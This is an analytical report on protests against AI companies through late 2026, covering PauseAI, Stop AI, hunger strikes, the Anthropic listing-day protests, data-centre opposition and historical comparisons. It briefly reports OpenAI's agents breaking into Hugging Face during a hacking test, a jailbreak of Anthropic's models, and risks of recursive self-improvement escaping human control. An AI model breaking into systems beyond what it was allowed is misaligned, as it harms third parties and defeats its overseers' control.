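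Mede and Volk's interviews suggest a similar problem. The scientists who stay most visible tend to be those who can tolerate hostility, so they may give a misleading impression of how others cope. Ithaka S+R found that 11% of respondents were looking for work outside academia or in another state or country because of restrictions on research. Those who leave American academia won't be included in the next survey of American academics.

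A survey's results also depend on who chooses to answer. Suppose activists had changed the work of 120 of the 20,000 biologists *Nature* emailed, or 0.6%. If a quarter of them answered because they wanted to describe their experience, *Nature* would have counted 30, almost the number it found. It would also have counted 30 if activists had changed the work of 1,200 biologists, or 6%, and fear had kept all but one in forty of them from answering. Kempner saw both reactions. Three scientists refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, and eight were enthusiastic about the study.

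Survey answers, like companies' public statements, can overstate or hide the effect of protest. Many scientists may not know why they changed course, because topics that attract protesters also bring more paperwork and expense, and researchers who switch to an easier subject rarely record how much each factor mattered.

Researchers could check some of these answers against publication records. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024) combined such records with 12 interviews to study NIH's investigations of scientists with ties to China. Scientists who had previously collaborated with China later published less in the life sciences, and most of those interviewed said the investigations had harmed their research. A similar study of protest could take every American laboratory that used monkeys in 2000 and compare those that activists targeted with similar ones they left alone.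 This would identify people who stopped publishing or switched to mice, but not students who never joined a monkey laboratory. If news of the attacks also frightened the other laboratories, the comparison would understate the effect.

Even an accurate percentage would give every researcher equal weight. If one of a hundred laboratories in a field closes, the survey figure is 1%, whether its work was routine or nobody else could do it. Few scientists could have replaced Nikos Logothetis when he gave up monkey research in Tübingen. But ten laboratories might drop a popular topic and delay its results by only a few months, because dozens of others were trying to answer the same question. To estimate how much protest set a field back, we would need to know which experiments stopped and whether anyone else took them up.

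## What have protests at AI companies changed so far?

Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers at AI companies about whether protest changed their work, as *Nature* did with biologists, so the evidence is what the companies have done and said in public. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that protesters outside an AI company have made it stop a training run, delay a model, close an office or change a policy. Employees have had more success. In 2018, Google staff got the company to give up a military contract, though another company took over the work and Google later dropped the pledge it had made in response to the protest.

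### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI, and it protests only lawfully. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, says the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's own list of past protests also includes gatherings a few days earlier at Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco.

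In its notice for the Brussels protest on 23 May, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were better prepared. Two weeks after the protest, Britain announced a summit, which it held at Bletchley Park that November while PauseAI demonstrated outside. Protest was probably not the reason for the summit. Prominent scientists had been warning about AI for months, and the British prime minister met the heads of three leading labs the day after the Brussels protest. Governments did not pause development, and by February 2026 PauseAI (2026) was asking the EU to start negotiating a global treaty to pause it.

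Stop AI split from PauseAI over tactics. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to break the law without violence. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out". They started Stop AI in 2024, and its members have blocked the entrances of AI companies. Stop AI's goal is also more drastic than a pause. Its published proposal calls for governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently.

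### Hunger strikes, marches and an occupation

In September 2025 Reichstadter delivered a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to stop developing frontier AI. Reichstadter then fasted outside the company's San Francisco office for 30 days. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), the fast inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to fast outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi ended his fast sooner. Neither company stopped developing frontier models. A hunger strike doesn't keep anyone from working, so it can only succeed through publicity or by troubling the people who walk past.

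Trazzi then helped organise a march in San Francisco in March 2026, under the name Stop the AI Race. The marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism quotes Trazzi's claim that it was "the biggest AI safety protest in US history". On 11 July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). These crowds were small compared with those of earlier movements. About 1,500 people protested at the FDA in 1988, and police arrested almost that many at the Seabrook nuclear site in one weekend.

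The August occupation had other aims. On 10 August more than 30 students entered the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, names the organisers as the climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, which opposes AI companies. They wanted politicians to "Dump Big Tech", and one organiser talked about jobs, drinking water and the industry's money in elections. OpenAI does not train models in its lobbying office, so even a much longer occupation would not have delayed research.

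### What is recursive self-improvement?

By November the San Francisco protesters had narrowed their demand to a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors with little or no help from people.

AI companies already do part of this. In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on its progress. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. TechSpot reports that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, but people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running.

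If a model could make those decisions too, it could develop a better model, which would be better at developing the next one. Suppose the first successor takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Five generations would then take about 23 months, instead of the 60 they would take if each needed twelve. Progress could be much slower if each generation had to wait for new chips or long experiments. But if it did speed up like this, people would have less and less time to test each model before it built the next. Anthropic acknowledged that a model able to build its successor could make it easier for humans to lose control.

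A ban would be hard to write because legislators would have to say how much of the development work an AI system may do before it counts as improving itself, and the labs have been automating that work gradually.

### Anthropic's listing day

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest public offering ever, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. One participant's post, *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026), gives the main demand as a government ban on recursive self-improvement, a voluntary halt by the labs, or both. Police arrested at least four people for blocking the front doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that one was Reichstadter, although Stop AI says it removed him from the group in 2025.

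Police also arrested at least four people at a separate protest at the Nasdaq site in New York. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* that the organisers worried pension funds would lose money on AI shares. Some protesters also objected to the US military's use of Claude. Neither protest stopped the listing.

Many of the San Francisco protesters hoped to persuade Anthropic's staff as well as legislators. Raemon wrote that employees needed a very strong reason to keep doing their jobs instead of arguing with their managers or lobbying politicians. Signs at the protest included jokes that few outsiders would understand, and Tadepalli (2026) complained in *The pro-Anthropic protest* that this made the protest look like "a family squabble". One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive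 self-improvement. Tadepalli thought the organisers could be blunter without losing sympathetic employees, because professors had not taken offence when their graduate students went on strike in 2022.

Four days after the listing, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met. Anthropic could meet one by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. It could meet another by ending all AI development and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Others depended on governments or on Callender's health. Callender was on the tenth day of the strike on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately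 reply to a request for comment.

### Threats and attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place, after callers told police that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, had threatened to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during an argument about whether to abandon nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI warned the security teams of the major AI companies and says it removed him from the group. PauseAI US condemned the threat and pointed out that its volunteers must sign a commitment to stay nonviolent and obey the law.

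On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters, according to federal charges reported in *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Two days later police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near the house, though Fortune (2026) reported that the circumstances were still unclear. Earlier that month someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers" (Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*).

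Both protest groups condemned the firebombing and said the suspect had never been a member. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

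Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups, told Goldman that people who keep insisting that extinction is near should not be surprised when a follower turns to extreme action. PauseAI counters that frightened people are more dangerous when they have no peaceful movement to join. One suspect's case isn't enough to show who is right. He had found two nonviolent groups, which offered him nothing he wanted to do but had not encouraged him to attack anyone.

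There is no sign that the attacks changed any research. When Dario Ringach was harassed, he could end his monkey experiments himself by sending an email. OpenAI has thousands of employees and large investors, who would probably carry on if Altman left. Some researchers may have turned down jobs at AI companies out of fear, but that would be hard to see from outside.

### Have any of the four outcomes changed?

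AI companies have not changed what they research in the way protesters wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI are still automating AI research, though people at both companies admit the danger. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, according to Fortune (2026). But the companies hope that more powerful models will help them make later ones safe, which gives them a reason to continue.

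Protests haven't slowed AI development either. No company has said that it postponed a model or a training run because of protesters. Companies keep their training plans secret, so an unannounced delay is possible, but protesters would normally want to claim credit for one, and none have.

The companies have not relocated their work either. The longest disruption was the two-hour occupation in Washington, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have the offices that protesters marched to in July.

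Oversight has changed a good deal, but for other reasons. This table covers four decisions by Anthropic, the main target of the November protests.

| Change in 2026 | More likely cause | Evidence that protest contributed |
|---|---|---|
| February: drops its commitment to pause even if rivals don't | Competition | None; protesters wanted the opposite |
| June: urges an industry-wide pause | Its own data on AI progress; critics suspect marketing | Weak: it came a few months after the March march |
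| June: withdraws its two newest models | US export controls | None |
| November: tells investors that its AI has passed a threshold that calls for precautions against recursive self-improvement | Progress of its own models | None |

The call for a pause is the change most likely to have resulted from protest, because it closely resembles what protesters had been saying. However, the companies may have influenced the protesters instead. Trazzi defended the March protest by pointing out that "the lab CEOs themselves" say the risk is real. Anthropic also kept developing its models. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted by Outlook Business, said the company wanted to attract attention before its share sale by getting people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take.

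The only direct response to activists from the head of a lab was a refusal. Some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors carried on. In a *New York Times* article quoted by Tadepalli, Jasmine Sun reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea and urged staff "to stop listening to outside activists". He argued that Anthropic has to stay ahead to keep the world safe, since its competitors wouldn't stop. The remark suggests that protesters' arguments were reaching employees, though employees could also have got them from colleagues or Anthropic's own publications.

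It is too early to judge the November protests. Only sixteen days had passed by 5 December, and frontier models take months to plan and train. The protests of 2023 to 2025 have had longer, and if they were going to change a company's policy directly, some sign would probably have appeared by now. Cambridge halted its riskier gene-splicing experiments a month after a newspaper ran the story, and MIT decided to give up the Draper Laboratory about a year after students asked for a moratorium on weapons research. New laws and changes in students' career choices could take much longer.

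### Amazon, Hugging Face and the experts

The largest interruption to a frontier lab in 2026 began with a complaint from one of its investors. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's newest models, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Masnick (2026) reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, and on 12 June the company shut off access for everyone. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and OpenAI also limited the first release of a model at the government's request.

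Protesters had asked the government to intervene, but nothing suggests that officials were responding to them. Officials worried about who could use the finished models, whereas the protesters wanted to stop companies from developing them. Anthropic's customers lost access for less than three weeks, and the order did not forbid the company from training a successor.

Protesters have also used security incidents in their arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Callender wanted Anthropic's proposed warning to mention the incident. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, so any safeguards that OpenAI adds now could be a response to the break-in or the lawsuit rather than to protests.

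Experts also put pressure on Anthropic just before the listing. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and called it "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster. Neither the statement nor the protest stopped the share sale. If Anthropic now tightens its policies, it will be hard to tell which of the two mattered, because they came a day apart and made similar complaints.

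### Google employees and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

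Protest almost certainly caused Google's decision to give up the contract. Google had been hoping for more work of this kind, no court or regulator had objected, and Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The contract was also small, so Google could keep employees its competitors would gladly have hired without losing much revenue.

The work continued without Google, much as missile research continued after MIT gave up the Draper Laboratory. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over a large part of it, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025, less than seven years after pledging not to build weapons, Google removed the pledge. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That December the Pentagon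 made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform for its staff.

Google had also become less tolerant of protest by then. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at two of its offices over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired about 50 employees and kept the contract. The sit-ins were more disruptive than the Maven letter, but far fewer employees took part and the contract was worth much more.

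Staff have resigned from frontier labs, but so far there has been no staff revolt on the scale of Google's over Maven in 2018. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training Anthropic's models, resigned in September 2026 over recursive self-improvement. His posts announcing the resignation drew millions of views, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) places him among the protesters on listing day. Anthropic has announced no change of course since he left. It would also have far more to lose by changing course than Google did, because better models are its main business.

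## What do the earlier cases predict for frontier AI labs and academic safety research?

Protests outside AI companies have changed little so far, and the earlier cases suggest that more of them won't change much either. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have a lot of money, and if one lab stopped, its competitors would carry on. Protesters are more likely to succeed with legislators and at data centres, which need land, electricity and permits. University researchers who study AI safety would be easier to disrupt than the labs, but protesters aren't trying to stop them.

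### Twelve cases and seven conditions

Seven conditions may help explain why protest changed some research much more than other research. In the table, "partners" are suppliers, customers, employers or anyone else who could hurt the work by withdrawing, and "allies" are people in office who sided with the protesters. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Fixed site | Easy to move | Vulnerable partners | Political allies | Scientists divided | Visible accident | Government interest | Result |
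|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, Cambridge | Yes | Yes | No | City council | Yes | No | Moderate | Seven-month halt, then local rules |
| Ice-minus bacteria | Yes | Partly | Few | County officials | Somewhat | No | Moderate | Four-year delay |
| GM crops, Europe | Yes | Yes | Supermarkets | Ministers | Little | Unrelated food scares | Mixed | Few trials left; many moved |
| Monkey research, Tübingen | Yes | Slowly | No | Few | Little | Undercover footage | Moderate | Ended there; team went to Shanghai |
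| Huntingdon | Yes | Partly | Bank, insurers | Few | Little | Undercover footage | Strong | Survived |
| Wyhl reactor | Yes | No | No | None (a court helped for a time) | Somewhat | No | Strong | No reactor |
| Kalkar breeder | Yes | No | Operators | State government | Yes | Chernobyl | Strong, then weak | Reactor never ran |
| Superphénix | Yes | No | No | Greens in government | Somewhat | Its own breakdowns | Strong, then weak | Closed early |
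| Draper Laboratory | Partly | Yes | MIT | Few | Yes | No | Strong | New owner, same work |
| XYY study | Partly | Yes | No | Few | Yes | No | Weak | Recruitment stopped |
| AIDS drug trials | No | Partly | Patients | Conservatives, some officials | Yes | The epidemic | Strong | Faster access, committee seats |
| Project Maven, Google | No | Yes | Google's staff | Few | Yes | No | Strong | Google left; Palantir took over |

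The outcomes track most closely with whether the protesters had allies in office. In all six cases with such allies, the work changed pace or came under new rules. In four of the other six, the work continued, sometimes under a new owner or in another country. It stopped in the remaining two. An occupation and then falling demand for electricity ended the Wyhl project, and one exhausted researcher was able to end the XYY study by himself.

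Strong government interest seems to have protected research. The British government arranged a bank account for Huntingdon when nobody else would, and the Pentagon kept paying for missile guidance and drone software after MIT and Google withdrew. The German and French governments gave up their breeder reactors only after the reactors had stopped making economic sense. An accident can help protesters, but the Cambridge council stopped experiments even though no accident had happened.

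With twelve cases and seven conditions, almost any theory will fit some of the evidence. The conditions also overlap, because protesters helped create some of their allies, and politicians like to join campaigns that are already winning. We can use the table to make reasonable guesses about AI, but not to determine how much each condition matters.

### Harrison's two studies

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests, made a similar comparison in 2023. In the first of two studies, Harrison asked whether the European campaign against GM crops showed that protesters could win a pause in American AI development. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and surveyed six historians, then spent about ten more hours on research into social movements.

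The second study covered six technologies: GM crops, nuclear power, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, experiments in cooling the planet, and CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Harrison looked for cases where companies or governments had strong reasons to continue and opponents feared serious harm. He spent only two to five hours reading about each case.

Harrison then estimated that protest had raised the chance of Europe's halt on new GM approvals by 30–50 percentage points and of Germany's exit from nuclear power by 10–30. A reader pointed out that the original calculation overstated the effect because it assumed the result was certain once people protested. Harrison corrected the definition, but the estimates rest on a few hours of reading, which can't support numbers this precise.

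Political allies mattered most in Harrison's analysis. Opponents of GM crops had sympathetic parties in government, while in 2023 it was unclear whether any politician supported an AI pause. Harrison thought this difference outweighed several reasons for optimism about AI protests, including public worry about AI and the defeat of a powerful biotechnology lobby in Europe. The finding agrees with the table above, but the two aren't independent because both include GM crops and nuclear power.

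Several parts of the analysis are now out of date. Some American politicians now want a pause. Harrison wrote that AI had not yet had a "trigger event", a shocking incident that brings people into a movement, but protesters can now point to the break-in at Hugging Face. Harrison valued Anthropic at about $5 billion and thought AI companies probably lobbied less than the biotechnology industry once had, but warned that this could change quickly. Anthropic has since held the largest public offering ever.

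Harrison doubted that strict state laws would work because companies could move to Texas. In September 2026 Texas froze some permits for data centres, which makes it a less obvious place to move. But Texas has not restricted the training of models, so the freeze doesn't refute Harrison's argument.

Companies' loss of a European market explains most of the sudden fall in GM field trials around 2000. Harrison also needs correcting on this point, having treated the destruction of trials as successful direct action that helped cause the fall.

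### Offices and data centres

An AI company's office is a poor target for anyone who wants to slow research, because staff can work from home and the models run in data centres elsewhere. Those data centres are AI's closest equivalent to a reactor site.

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition ended 16 American data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects represented about $64 billion of planned investment. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

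Most local pauses on data centres have delayed very little. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by the industry tracker SemiAnalysis. The firm found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in areas with a moratorium, but expected delays to only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Most of the other projects were already protected from the new rules or would not need the affected permit until after the pause.

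That audit left out the Texas freeze, which could matter much more. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that builders had started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. They expect the country to add another 62 gigawatts in 2028, most of which builders had not started. Texas accounts for almost 30% of the 2028 total. Some developers can absorb the delay if the state resumes issuing permits in December, but the freeze will last close to a year if the state waits for new laws to take effect.

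Timing also mattered in protests against nuclear power. The occupiers at Wyhl stopped a reactor when construction had barely begun, while the protesters at Kalkar arrived four years into construction and didn't stop it. Opponents of data centres therefore have a better chance of stopping projects planned for 2028 than those planned for 2027.

When opponents stop a data centre, the company can look for a site in another county, state or country. Finding one with enough electricity may take a while, but a finished model is far easier to move than a monkey laboratory. Rival companies would also continue, so if protesters somehow closed one frontier lab, its customers could switch to another, much as the Pentagon turned to Palantir.

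### Investors, politicians and employees

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty could drive away Huntingdon's bank because Huntingdon was a small customer that brought the bank a lot of trouble. AI companies' partners have far more at stake. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that companies had signed $1.3 trillion of data centre leases in 2026 by mid-October, and that builders were working on about 60 gigawatts of capacity. Landlords with large leases want the buildings finished. A customer boycott would also be hard to organise, and Harrison considered one infeasible because AI has so many uses.

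Political support for protesters' demands has grown much faster. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

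Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump could veto it even if a later Congress passed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Still, the bill gives protesters a demand that legislators can vote on, which they didn't have in 2023.

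Data centres have drawn wider opposition. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by 4 November 2026 voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control. Planetizen, the planning news site that published McLaren's report, reported that some leading House Democrats had called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

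These voters may not oppose AI research itself. Greenwood lists electricity and water use, noise, emissions and the cost of infrastructure among their concerns. Someone who votes against a noisy data center nearby may not mind if the company trains the same model two states away. A company could also satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power lines and using less water, but those changes wouldn't reassure someone who fears superintelligence.

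The European campaign against GM crops united people with different motives, including shoppers, farmers and environmentalists. A similar coalition could form against AI, but its members would have to agree on a demand that affects research as well as buildings. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a research grant proposal, says that polls show majority support for pausing risky AI research but that few people take part in campaigns.

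Some people who build AI agree with the protesters. Cappelletti names two current employees who supported the Sanders–Casar bill: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Like the geneticists who criticised the XYY study, they can speak about the work from experience. Employees also have some bargaining power, as Google's staff showed when thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven. But a few endorsements won't put the same pressure on a lab, especially to slow down its main business.

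### An accident and a race

The break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a concrete example of what can go wrong. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on conservative and liberal focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as job losses, then describing the break-in, then warning of catastrophes. This case for safeguards appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women. However, people who like a message in a focus group may never write to a legislator, let alone join a protest.

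Chernobyl increased protest most in Germany, where a strong movement was already active. If that pattern holds for AI, a serious accident now would have more effect than one in early 2023, before PauseAI existed or Congress had a bill to consider.

The American government's interest in AI makes a pause less likely. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China. A government with this view has good reason to protect its labs from protesters. According to Roll Call, Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If the United States and China agreed on limits, the argument for racing would be much weaker.

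Governments that value a technology may also want to control it, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw its newest models in June. Strong government interest therefore makes a halt less likely but could make stricter oversight more likely.

### Is AI too valuable for these comparisons?

A critic of Harrison's work argued that none of these earlier campaigns faced companies that could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered so important for competing with other countries. On this view, AI is more like railways than CFCs, and lessons from those smaller campaigns could mislead protesters.

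Harrison replied that governments had given up valuable technologies before. Sweden, for example, abandoned a nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s. In 2010 Germany passed a law that let nuclear reactors run for longer, and electricity companies stood to gain about €73 billion from it. The government reversed that extension the next year, after the Fukushima disaster.

These examples show that money and strategic value don't make a technology unstoppable. But €73 billion over many years is far less than $1.3 trillion of leases in less than ten months. And Sweden decided that a small nuclear arsenal might draw it into a war, whereas American leaders believe that giving up AI would let China win. The critic is probably right that the earlier cases make a pause look easier than it would be.

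The objection is weaker against predictions about oversight, because a lab can earn a lot of money while following strict rules, as drug companies do. People would also keep the AI they already use during a pause on new models, so voters might give up less than the industry's size suggests.

### Do disruptive tactics win or lose support?

Protesters need political allies, so they have reason to worry about how disruption affects public opinion. Researchers usually test this by showing people descriptions of protests and asking for their views. Participants generally like disruptive protesters less than peaceful ones. The results are mixed on whether people also turn against the cause, and on whether a disruptive group makes moderate groups look more reasonable.

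*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, threw blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. Average support for that group was 5.25 among people who had read about the disruptive tactics and 5.01 among the others.

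A second experiment, on climate groups, also found a small increase in support for the moderate group, from 69 to 73 points. The other group's extreme tactics made the moderate group look better by contrast, but its extreme goals had little effect on support for the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues warn that the contrast may have been stronger because people read about the two groups one after the other.

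A larger French experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no such benefit. Some of its 8,001 participants read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

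German researchers found less harm to the cause. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave about 1,700 volunteers an invented news report about a protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, and in others they blocked the street. Readers approved less of the blockade, but their support for the protesters' demands did not change significantly. Schürmann's *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* also found that confrontation reduced sympathy for climate protesters without changing support for their policies. The loss of sympathy came mostly from left-leaning people, since right-leaning people had little sympathy to begin with.

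In one experiment with 511 people in Britain, extreme protests made participants think worse of the protesters but worry more about climate change and feel readier to act, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). A review of the wider evidence, described in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radical groups can help or hurt moderate ones, and that violence tends to hurt them.

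It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI. Most people already have an opinion about climate change, so one unpleasant protest may not change it. Opinions about AI may be less settled, so disruption could do more harm or more good. *Do protests work?* cautions that what people say in experiments may not match what they do. These studies also tested the general public, whereas the protesters outside Anthropic also wanted to persuade its employees, who might react differently to someone blocking their door.

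A blockade of an AI company would probably make the protesters less popular but have little effect on support for regulation. Violence is a bigger risk to the cause, because it might turn people against peaceful groups as well. Many AI safety advocates seem reluctant to join even a blockade. Pho describes a gap between the urgency of their warnings and their openness to drastic measures.

### Predictions for the labs

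The predictions below run to the end of 2028.

| Outcome | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Unless a law forbids it or a large share of staff revolt, no frontier lab will stop automating AI research because of protest | A lab drops this work and cites protest, while its rivals continue |
| Pace | Protests at offices will not delay new models. If Texas and other large states freeze permits well into 2027, the country will add clearly less than 62 gigawatts in 2028 | A blockade makes a lab postpone a model, or the freezes last and the country still adds about 62 gigawatts |
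| Place | If most restrictions stay local, companies will build most of the blocked capacity somewhere else | Companies do not replace most of the projects that opponents stopped |
| Oversight | If a serious accident happens while allies in Congress have a bill ready, binding federal rules will probably follow within two years | Such an accident happens, and two years later AI companies still face no new binding federal rules |

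The safest prediction is that protest will not make frontier labs stop working on more capable models. None of the earlier protests made a large, well-funded organisation give up its main line of work while its rivals carried on. Google had many other contracts when it left Project Maven, but a frontier lab that stopped improving its models would soon lose its customers.

The prediction about pace is harder to test. Even without opposition, the country could add less capacity in 2028 because of a shortage of chips, workers or money. Comparing states with and without permit freezes would help. If growth slowed equally in both, the freezes probably weren't the main cause. Fewer data centres also wouldn't delay research by the same proportion, because a lab could give more of its computers to training and fewer to customers.

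Congress's response is the hardest to predict. Trump opposes stricter oversight, though Cappelletti notes that this puts him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Some companies might prefer one federal law to many state laws, as Harvard did for gene splicing in 1977. AI legislation could easily run into the same dispute as the gene-splicing legislation did, over whether federal law should override stricter local rules.

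New rules may also restrict protesters, as they did after the attacks on animal laboratories. If people keep attacking AI executives or data centres, American legislators will probably propose similar laws for AI.

### Academic safety research

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing whether a model deceives its users. Those at universities usually have much less money and computing power than the labs and work in buildings that are easier to enter. They may also depend on AI companies for grants, model access or jobs for their students. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* observes that people who worry about AI safety often work at frontier labs. A campaign against the companies could therefore hurt people who share the protesters' fears, much as attacks on GM trials destroyed studies of the crops' risks.

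Universities have also conceded faster than most companies. Stanford restricted classified research about two weeks after the 1969 occupation began. One of Harrison's cases was a Harvard project to study whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people, objected in an open letter to a test flight in Sweden, and the university's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later.

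Protest could affect academic safety research in at least four ways. It isn't known whether protest has had any of these effects yet, and small ones would be easy to miss.

Protest might bring more funding for AI safety research. Revlon paid for research on alternatives to animal tests after Henry Spira's campaign. An AI company could answer its critics in the same way, or legislators could pay universities to check companies' safety claims. But governments and companies already have other reasons to fund safety research, so a new grant after a march would be weak evidence that protest had helped. A grant for work on a question that protesters had raised and funders had previously ignored would be stronger evidence.

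Researchers might also avoid certain funders or, like some of the scientists in Kempner's survey, certain topics. In AI, the most exposed topics are probably those that look dangerous out of context. For example, a researcher may train a small model to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception, and a hostile headline could describe this as an attempt to build a dangerous machine. A survey like Kempner's could ask AI researchers whether they had dropped particular studies.

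A university that refused money from AI companies would be more independent of them but might have to run smaller experiments. If students organise a long campaign against this money at several universities, at least one university will probably restrict such funding within a year. If none does, universities are less sensitive to protest than the Stanford and Harvard cases suggest.

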